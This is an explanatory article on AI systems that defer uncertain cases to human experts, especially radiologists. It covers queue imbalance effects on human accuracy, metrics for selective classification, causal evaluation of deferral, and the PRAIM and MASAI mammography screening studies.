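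A class can dominate the queue if it is rare in the training data but common among new cases. Pesenti and colleagues created this situation by removing examples of one class from the training data. On galaxy photographs, that class's share of the deferred cases rose from 53% to 91% with the threshold and from 51% to 90% with the surrogate. It rose less with the comparison with human error, from 46% to 67%. On hateful and offensive tweets, the share was 90% or more with all three rules after the removal. A hospital where a disease is common could face the same problem if it bought a classifier trained where the disease was rare.

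The researchers then tested how such a queue affects people. They recruited 300 people online and kept the results of the 226 who left the browser tab at most once. Each participant classified 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth and received no feedback. The researchers told participants that a model had selected the images to pass to a person. They took all the images from those the surrogate had deferred, leaving out unclear ones. One group saw equal numbers of each class, and in the other two groups one class made up 90% of the images.

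| | Balanced | 90% smooth | 90% non-smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on smooth galaxies | 72% | 62% | 79% |
| Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | about 78% | 86% | about 65% |
| Accuracy on all images | 75% | 65% | 66% |

People did worse on whichever class made up most of their cases. The odds of a right answer on smooth galaxies were 2.2 times as high in the balanced group as in the mostly smooth group, and the odds on non-smooth galaxies were 1.9 times as high in the balanced group as in the mostly non-smooth group. Accuracy did not change over the session, so neither fatigue nor a slow start explains the difference.

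The participants could still tell the classes apart almost as well. The simple average of the two class accuracies was 75% in the balanced group, 74% in the mostly smooth group and about 72% in the mostly non-smooth group. But how readily people gave each answer changed. The mostly smooth group called about 57% of the images smooth, although 90% were. Answering "smooth" every time would have given an accuracy of 90%, compared with the group's 65%.

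### Three explanations

Pesenti and colleagues favour an explanation from research on multiple-choice exams, called the test-taker's effect. Students expect the correct answers to be spread fairly evenly, so after several "B" answers in a row they begin to doubt themselves and may change a right answer. Participants who expected a mixture of galaxies could have reacted the same way to a long run of smooth ones. Everyone saw six examples of each class during the preparation, which may have encouraged this expectation.

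To test this, the researchers looked at the trials on which people switched to the other answer. In both unbalanced groups, but not in the balanced group, a switch was less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers do not consider it conclusive.

The same pattern could appear even if people ignored runs. In the mostly smooth group, most long runs are of "smooth" answers, so they usually end with a switch to "non-smooth". That answer was right only about 20% of the time, because few images were non-smooth. If people had judged every image independently at the accuracies in the table, switches would have been right 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after a run of five. The study's model allowed for differences between images, which may remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

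The rival explanation is the prevalence effect, the tendency of people to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare. Researchers have found it in airport security and breast cancer screening. It predicts the lowest accuracy on the rare class, the opposite of what happened with the galaxies.

Feedback is a third possible explanation, and it could reconcile the two findings. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, asked people to judge whether coloured dots were blue. Partway through, they reduced the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% without telling the participants. People who learned after each answer whether it was right became less willing to call a dot blue, while those without feedback became more willing. The researchers suggest that people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now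 false alarms, while people without it notice only that they keep saying "no" and so start to say "yes" more often. The galaxy participants, who also had no feedback, gave the rare answer too often as well.

None of the galaxy participants was a specialist. The closest evidence on professionals comes from *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025). The study compared how well 21 medical specialists, mostly laboratory technologists, and 25 novices recognised blast cells, abnormal white blood cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. Each person judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without. In each set of 360, blast cells made up 50% of the first 120 images and 20% of the other 240.

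The specialists were right on 79.7% of images and the novices on 67.7%. With feedback, both groups became less willing to answer "blast" when blast cells became rarer, though the specialists changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly. This suggests that specialists, unlike the participants in the galaxy study, may not choose a rare class too often, but the study was small and 20% is a milder imbalance than 10%.

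In the same study, people who started with feedback became cautious as blast cells grew rare. When the feedback stopped and the share of blast cells returned to 50%, both specialists and novices stayed cautious. Specialists who started without feedback were cautious from the beginning, perhaps because abnormal cells are uncommon in their daily work. A radiologist used to a low rate of disease might therefore miss abnormal images when a deferral system starts sending a queue with many more of them. Lyu and colleagues note that in many large hospitals an automated analyser already screens blood samples first, so technologists see a higher share of abnormal images than the original samples contained.

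### Choosing what the person sees

If a prediction helps on some cases and misleads on others, the system can choose when to show it. *Should I stay or should I show?* proposes this for settings in which the person makes every decision. Let $r_0(x)$ be the person's chance of error on case $x$ without the extra information and $r_1(x)$ the chance with it. The value of showing the information is

$$\text{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x).$$

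If the system may show it on at most a share $B$ of cases, the best policy picks the cases with the highest values and never shows it where the value is negative. The method estimates the two risks class by class:

$$r_D(x) = \sum_y p_y(x)\,q_{D,y}(x),$$

where $D$ is 1 if the person sees the information and 0 otherwise, $p_y(x)$ is the chance that the true label is $y$, and $q_{D,y}(x)$ is the person's chance of error when it is.

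Suppose a radiologist misses 20% of abnormal images and wrongly flags 10% of normal ones. When the radiologist sees the classifier's prediction, these rates become 10% and 25%. For an image with a 70% chance of being abnormal, showing the prediction lowers the risk of error from 0.17 to 0.145, so the system should show it. For an image with a 30% chance, showing the prediction raises the risk from 0.13 to 0.205, so the system should withhold it. To learn these rates, the developer needs at least two people's decisions on each training case, one made with the prediction and one without.

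The paper tested the policy on answers people had already given. On emails that might be fraudulent, always showing a model's prediction lowered accuracy from about 79% to 76%. Accuracy rose to 81% when the policy chose which emails to show it on, up to 30% of them. Showing the prediction only on the emails a classifier was least certain about never did better than showing nothing, since the hard cases aren't necessarily the ones where the prediction helps.

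Two further experiments, with 545 people in total, compared this policy with letting people request help themselves. Each person judged 20 emails or 20 distorted photographs and could receive help on at most 6 or 14 of them. For the photographs, the help was a prediction set. The last column shows how accurate the policy group would have been if the model's answer had replaced the person's whenever help appeared.

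| Task | People request help | Policy chooses | Policy chooses, model's answer replaces the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 83% | 82% | 85% |
| Photographs | 77% | 80% | 82% |

The policy did significantly better than people's own requests on photographs but not on emails. On emails, people followed 96% of the advice they requested and 85% of the unrequested advice. People may value help more when they choose it. Or they may ask mainly when they have no firm opinion, in which case they would follow the advice more often anyway.

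Earlier work also suggests that people are not good at deciding when to ask for help. In experiments by Gupta et al. (2019), people and an AI together outperformed the AI alone when the AI delegated cases to people, but not when people delegated to the AI. The participants tried to follow a strategy for delegating but could not judge their own ability well enough.

Selective disclosure and deferral can also work together. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) let the system choose between the AI alone, radiologists alone and radiologists who see the AI's output. They measured accuracy over 14 findings on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance.

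| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 91.9% |
| AI alone | 92.0% |
| Radiologists with AI | 92.3% |
| Deferral to radiologists without AI | 92.0% |
| Choice of all three | 97.5% |

The gain from the third option is surprisingly large. The system reached the same 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding, so a table listing the best of the three options for each finding might work as well. The researchers also pooled the readings of several radiologists into one, which may not reflect how any single radiologist would perform. They repeated the experiment on two larger datasets but had to simulate the AI-assisted readings. Because radiologists made the real readings outside a deferral system, the test didn't measure how they would react to a queue of deferred cases.

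*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general theory in which the system jointly chooses whether to ask a person, what to show them, and how to combine their answer with the machine's. A model learns to predict the outcome of every combination of these choices, and the system favours the one with the lowest expected loss, including the cost of asking. If the radiologist's time becomes more expensive, the hospital can change that cost without retraining the model. The data are hard to collect, because the model has to learn from cases on which people saw each possible message. A hospital with one or two radiologists could probably compare only a few messages.

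### Setting up the queue

On this evidence, a hospital might start by telling radiologists when the system has deferred an image, without showing them its prediction. It could then show the prediction on a random half of the deferred images and compare the radiologists' error rates with and without it.

The mix of cases is harder to get right. Adding ordinary cases to the queue brings its mix closer to the whole hospital's, but doesn't always make it more balanced. In the collapsed-lung example, adding 100 ordinary X-rays to the 100 deferred ones would lower the share with the condition from about 14% to 8%. This might suit radiologists who are used to seeing the condition rarely. If 90 of the 100 cases in a queue belong to one class, the hospital could add 80 that the classifier confidently assigns to the other. The queue would then be nearly balanced, but the radiologist would have 80%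 more images to read.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest an easier remedy, which is to warn people that the deferred cases may be unevenly distributed. They did not test it, and it could have side effects. According to Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, earlier experiments found that both novices and experts became more reluctant to report a rare class when they knew how rare it was. That reluctance would have reduced total errors on the galaxies, but in a hospital it could mean more missed disease.

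Whatever the hospital chooses, it should measure the radiologist's accuracy again on cases that came through the queue, showing the same messages and checking the answers against a diagnosis from another source. About 200 such images from group B would be enough to show whether the radiologist still outperforms the classifier there. The hospital should also estimate accuracy separately for normal and abnormal images, since the galaxy participants did better on one class and worse on the other. This needs more data, because if only 20 of the 200 images are abnormal and the radiologist is right on about 90% of them, the standard error for those is nearly seven percentage points.

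The new estimates may change which cases the system should defer, and so change the queue again. The developer has to repeat the measurement after any large change to the deferral rule. Including a few unmarked, randomly chosen ordinary cases each time would help show whether the radiologist's reading has changed or the deferred cases have become harder.

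## Testing a system that rejects or defers

Besides measuring the radiologist's accuracy on deferred images, the hospital has to find out whether the classifier and the radiologist do better together than either would alone. It can test this on stored images with confirmed diagnoses, then in a trial, and then for as long as the system is in use.

### Counting the outcomes

The first step is to run the classifier on every stored image, including those the system would reject, and sort the results into the four outcomes that Hendrickx and colleagues describe. With a threshold of 0.70, the running example gives these counts.

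| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 846 true accepts | 60 false rejects |
| Classifier wrong | 54 false accepts | 40 true rejects |

As before, coverage is 90% and accuracy on the accepted images is 94%. A developer can raise that accuracy simply by rejecting more, so it needs a counterpart that looks at the rejected images. One option divides the ratio of wrong to right answers among rejected images by the same ratio among all images:

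$$\frac{40/60}{94/906} = 6.4.$$

If the system also rejects group B, accuracy on the accepted images rises to 98% but this second measure falls to 3.5, so each measure alone would lead to a different choice.

A third measure adds the true accepts and true rejects, which gives 886/1,000, or 88.6%. That is lower than the 90.6% the classifier gets without rejecting anything. The measure counts a discarded right answer as heavily as an undetected error, so rejecting an image raises the score only if the classifier is more likely to be wrong than right. With two labels and accurate probabilities, that never happens. A hospital that considers errors worse than rejections should compare total costs instead, as in Chow's rule.

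Testing a system that defers requires counting the expert's right and wrong answers too. Suppose the system defers the 200 images in group B to a radiologist, whose errors are independent of the classifier's. Both are right on 144 images, only the radiologist on 36, only the classifier on 16 and neither on 4. Deferral gains 36 right answers and loses 16. The 144 images would count as false rejects in the first table, but deferring them here only takes up the radiologist's time.

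### Curves and the area under them

These counts describe one threshold. An accuracy-reject curve covers every threshold by plotting accuracy on the accepted cases against the rejection rate. If one system's curve is higher everywhere, that system is the better choice. Often the curves cross, as they do for systems X and Y in this made-up test with ten cases. The second column gives the positions of the wrong answers when the cases are ranked by confidence, highest first.

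| System | Wrong answers | Accuracy at 40% coverage | Accuracy at 90% coverage | Average selective risk | Average share of all cases wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st, 10th | 75% | 89% | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Y | 5th, 6th | 100% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Z | 4th, 5th, 6th | 75% | 67% | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The curves of X and Y cross at 50% coverage. X is better for a hospital that wants the classifier to decide 90% of cases, and Y for one that wants it to decide 40%.

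Researchers often reduce each curve to the area under it, called AURC. Hendrickx and colleagues use this abbreviation for the area under the accuracy curve, where higher is better, but many other papers use it for the area under the selective risk curve, where lower is better. The fifth column approximates the second version by averaging the selective risk over the ten possible coverages.

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object that this area gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. X's most confident answer is wrong, so its selective risk is 100% at the lowest coverage, 50% at the next and 33% at the one after. This makes X look worse than Z, even though Z makes more errors overall and its confidence score ranks right answers above wrong ones less often (43% of pairs, compared with 50% for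 X).

Their alternative divides the accepted errors by the number of all cases rather than the number of accepted ones. In the running example, that is 54/1,000, or 5.4%, instead of 54/900, or 6%. The 6% is what a patient with an accepted X-ray would want to know. The 5.4% tells the hospital how many undetected errors to expect among all its patients. The area under the curve of this second quantity is called AUGRC. With many cases, it equals

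$$(1-u)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy and $u$ is the chance that a random right answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. Improving either $a$ or $u$ always improves the result. For the hospital's classifier, $a$ is 0.906 and $u$ is about 0.83, so AUGRC is 1.9%. A perfect confidence score would give 0.4% and a random one 4.7%.

The choice of measure affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of them. On CIFAR-10, AURC rated a system with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking above its competitor, because the competitor had made a few very confident errors. The photographs involved were ambiguous or mislabelled, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the test data.

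AUGRC is a better summary for researchers who compare methods in general. It doesn't help a hospital choose between X and Y, because both have the same value. Both areas average over coverages the hospital would never use. Once the hospital knows roughly how many images its radiologists can read, it should compare systems at the corresponding coverage. Some systems, such as SelectiveNet, would also need retraining for every point on the curve.

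### Four comparisons at the same coverage

A test of a deferral system needs at least four baselines: the classifier alone, the expert alone, random deferral and a plain confidence threshold. The last two must defer as many cases as the system under test. The table gives the results for the hospital when the radiologist reads 200 of the 1,000 images.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Radiologist alone (all 1,000 images) | 90.0% |
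| Random deferral | 90.5% |
| Classifier alone | 90.6% |
| Confidence threshold (C and half of B) | 91.1% |
| Deferral of group B | 92.6% |

Random deferral shows how much of an improvement comes merely from using a better decision-maker more often. If the radiologist were right on 99% of images of every kind, deferring 200 images at random would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. A developer who compared the system only with the classifier without deferral might credit the deferral rule with that gain.

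The confidence threshold is the hardest of these baselines to beat in practice, as the benchmarks with human answers showed. It performs worst when the expert is a specialist or the data have changed, so the test should include such cases if the hospital expects them.

A small test can easily miss the difference between two good systems. In the table, the best rule beats the threshold by 15 images in 1,000. If the two parties' errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is nearly nine images, so a test on 1,000 images would miss it more often than not. With 4,000 images, the expected difference is 60 and the standard error is about 17, so the test would usually detect it.

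### Why records from a working system mislead

Once the system is running, the radiologist reads only the deferred images, and the software might not store the classifier's answers for those. The obvious comparison is then between the classifier's accuracy on the images it kept and the radiologist's accuracy on the deferred ones.

Suppose the system follows the best rule and defers group B. The classifier is right on 746 of the 800 images in A and C, or 93%. The radiologist is right on 90% of B, where the classifier would have been right on only 80%. A manager who saw only the 93% and 90% figures might conclude that the radiologist was the weaker reader and reduce deferral.

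Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, treat this as a causal problem. Every case has two potential outcomes, one if the expert decides and one if the classifier does, and the effect of deferral is the difference between them. The effects the hospital can estimate depend on which of these outcomes it has recorded.

If the classifier's answers are available for every case, the hospital knows both outcomes for each deferred one. The average effect on deferred cases is

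$$\text{expert's accuracy on deferred cases} - \text{classifier's accuracy on deferred cases}.$$

For group B, the effect per deferred image is 90% − 80%, or ten percentage points. Multiplying this by the share of cases deferred gives the whole system's improvement over the classifier alone: 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points. A system that deferred only ten images, all very well suited to deferral, might have a very large effect per deferred image but barely improve the hospital's overall accuracy.

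Palomba and colleagues estimated these effects for seven deferral systems on one synthetic and four real datasets. On CIFAR-10H, when the best system deferred 10% of the photographs, people were 26.5 points more accurate on them than the classifier would have been. On photographs of galaxies, the effect was negative at coverages below 70%. At 80% and 90% it was positive (6.8 and 9.6 points) but not statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests. The paper concludes that deferral would not improve on full automation on these photographs. That seems too strong, because a nonsignificant result does not rule out a gain.

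The same method can show which groups benefit from deferral. On chest X-rays at 80% coverage, deferral raised accuracy on the deferred images of men by 26 points. The effect for women was smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues infer that the system helped men but not women. But the test set had fewer than 900 images, so fewer than 200 were deferred, men and women combined. A hospital should test whether the two effects differ before drawing this conclusion.

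### When only one answer is known

The classifier's answers on deferred cases are sometimes unavailable, for example to an outside auditor. Conversely, when a hospital introduces a classifier into work that radiologists used to do alone, nobody records how the radiologists would have read the images the classifier does not defer.

In this situation, Palomba and colleagues use regression discontinuity, a method that economists apply to policies with a cut-off. The system gives each case a score $K$ and defers it if the score reaches the threshold $\kappa$. Cases just below and just above $\kappa$ should be nearly alike, but the classifier decides the first group and the expert the second. The difference in accuracy at the threshold therefore estimates the effect of deferring such cases:

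$$\tau = \lim_{k \downarrow \kappa} P(\text{right} \mid K = k) - \lim_{k \uparrow \kappa} P(\text{right} \mid K = k).$$

Suppose the classifier is right on 86% of the images just below the threshold and the radiologist on 89% of those just above it. Deferring slightly more images would gain about three right answers for every extra hundred deferred. At the best threshold, the difference in accuracy equals the cost of asking the radiologist, or zero if asking costs nothing. On the synthetic data, the estimated difference was close to zero at the coverages where the whole system was most accurate.

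The method has two serious limits. It cannot estimate the effect for cases far from the threshold, and it needs a lot of data close to the threshold. With 200 images on each side, the standard error in this example would be about 3.3 points, larger than the effect. Most of the estimates on real datasets were not significant.

It also assumes that neither party's accuracy changes abruptly at the threshold for some other reason. This assumption would fail if a radiologist concentrated harder on deferred images, or if staff could influence the score to get a second opinion. Palomba and colleagues suggest checking that the number of cases doesn't jump at the threshold, and that nothing deferral can't affect, such as the patients' age, jumps there either. They also suggest checking that accuracy doesn't jump at made-up thresholds elsewhere. Failing any of these checks casts doubt on the estimate,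 but passing them all doesn't prove the assumption.

Random deferral would avoid the problem. Palomba and colleagues reject it as impractical and unethical, which is reasonable if it means withholding a radiologist from patients who need one. The objection is much weaker if a radiologist also reads a random sample of the images the classifier has decided, since this takes nothing away from patients. The hospital can avoid the other half of the problem at almost no cost by storing the classifier's answer on every deferred image without showing it to anyone.

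### Replaying old records

Most medical evidence on deferral comes from retrospective studies, which apply a new rule to old images and the decisions doctors made at the time. CoDoC, a deferral method added to a finished classifier, compares the classifier's accuracy with the doctors' at each level of confidence. In a well-known retrospective study, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) applied it to records from a British breast screening programme in which two radiologists read every examination. With the same rate of missed cancers, CoDoC would have reduced false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%.

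Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a simpler rule called decision referral on past examinations. The AI decides when it is confident that an examination is normal or highly suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. This is ambiguity rejection, since the rule uses only the AI's score. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, report that it gave better results than the AI or the radiologists alone.

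Replaying old readings is quick and puts no patient at risk. But if the AI flags a woman whom the radiologists did not recall, the records often don't show whether the AI was right, because nobody examined her further at the time. Old readings also can't show how radiologists would react to deferred cases.

### PRAIM

Eisemann and colleagues therefore studied a form of decision referral in everyday use. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists and 12 sites in the German breast screening programme from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists normally read each examination independently. If either finds it suspicious, a meeting of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

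In PRAIM, the AI tagged 57% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it displayed a warning and marked the area only after a radiologist had called the examination normal. It gave no prediction on the rest. Radiologists still read every examination, so PRAIM did not test deferral itself. It is closest to uncertainty estimation, since people decide every case and see the AI's prediction only when the AI is confident.

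After statistical adjustment, the radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it. Radiologists accepted 1,077 warnings, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

In PRAIM, radiologists chose the software for each examination instead of having it assigned at random. Some chose after seeing the AI's tag, reading the "normal" examinations with the AI software and switching to another program for the rest. The researchers had to abandon their planned analysis and weight the examinations so that the groups read with and without the AI had a similar mix of radiologists and AI tags. Before weighting, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.4 without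 it, so the finding that recalls did not rise depends on the weighting. A check with a placebo intervention found almost no effect, as it should, but with a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

It is also unclear how many of the additional cancers would have harmed anyone. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that is confined to the milk ducts and may never spread. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

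PRAIM did not measure how much work the AI saved, because the researchers could not record reading times without it. They calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. Readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the AI. But radiologists already spent less time on these examinations, an average of 39 seconds compared with 67 for the others, so skipping them would save less than half of the reading time. The calculation also replays past examinations, though recent ones, and it leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

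### MASAI

A randomised trial avoids the problem of radiologists choosing their own cases. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

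Here, unlike in earlier sections, the model's score determines how many people read a case. The AI never decides a case alone. Raghu and colleagues similarly proposed using the time saved by automation for second readings.

The trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. The final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are found after a normal screening and before the next one is due. They are the best available measure of what screening missed.

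| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women not recalled (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to count an increase of up to 20% as no worse, and the upper limit is just below that. The trial therefore shows that halving the readings for most women did not cause many more missed cancers. It does not show that the AI reduced them, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the result under the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases".

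The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening found 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without, in groups of almost equal size. Screening with the AI therefore found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers in the following two years, so most of the additional cancers would apparently not have caused symptoms in that time. Some are probably slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have found, and some may never have needed treatment. The cancer prevention panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round should help settle this, since earlier detection would leave fewer cancers to find.

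MASAI changed both the number of readers and the marks on the images, so it can't show how much each contributed. It is still much stronger evidence that a score can safely redirect radiologists' time than PRAIM or any replay is. Neither study tested whether an AI can safely decide cases that no radiologist reads. An even larger trial, which England launched in November 2026, may add to the evidence. The £10 million study is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, as CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports.

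### After launch

A good trial result applies only to the software, staff and patients in the trial, and all three change over time. For every case, the hospital should store the score, the classifier's answer, the person's answer, the software version and the eventual diagnosis, so that it can track a few figures over time.

Coverage is the easiest measure to monitor, because it requires no diagnoses. If the system normally defers 100 of 1,000 images, chance alone will rarely move the number below 80 or above 120. A larger change suggests new equipment, different patients or a fault. The hospital should also check the mix of labels among the deferred images, since an unbalanced queue can make people less accurate. It should also count how often staff bypass the system. In PRAIM, the researchers learned by talking to radiologists that some were switching software according to the tag.

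The earlier example of a new scanner showed why the hospital also has to audit accepted images. In a random sample of 100 accepted images, the rise in the error rate from 6% to 9.3% could easily go unnoticed, because the standard error is 2.4 points. Seeing it clearly would take about 600 images. But all the additional errors are in group B, where the error rate rose from 20% to 35%. A sample of 100 images from that group has a standard error of four points and would almost certainly reveal the increase. Audits should therefore concentrate on accepted cases with lower confidence, but include a smaller random sample of the rest in case the classifier has started making errors with high confidence.

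Audits of this size don't work when errors are very rare. In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations the AI had tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. An audit of 1,000 such examinations would probably find none. A screening programme instead has to link its records to later cancer diagnoses, which means waiting about two years.

For deferred cases, the most useful figure is the expert's accuracy minus the classifier's on the same images, which the hospital can compare with the cost of asking the expert. From a month with 200 deferred images from group B, the hospital would estimate this difference at ten percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven. It should probably look at several months together before changing the rule.

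Testers should calculate each performance figure separately for groups defined by characteristics such as sex, age band or scanner, because a stable average can hide a decline in one group. Small groups may need a year of data. Tracking the share of each group's cases that the system defers is also useful, because this share changes faster than accuracy and can be calculated without diagnoses.

Software updates need testing again before they go live. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a screening program, the older of which MASAI had used. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one, but did no better on interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, such a change would alter which women get a second reader, even if the threshold stayed the same. PRAIM's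 software was updated ten times during the study, and three of those updates changed the AI models. A hospital can keep a fixed set of images with confirmed diagnoses, run each new version on it, and reset the threshold before using that version on patients.
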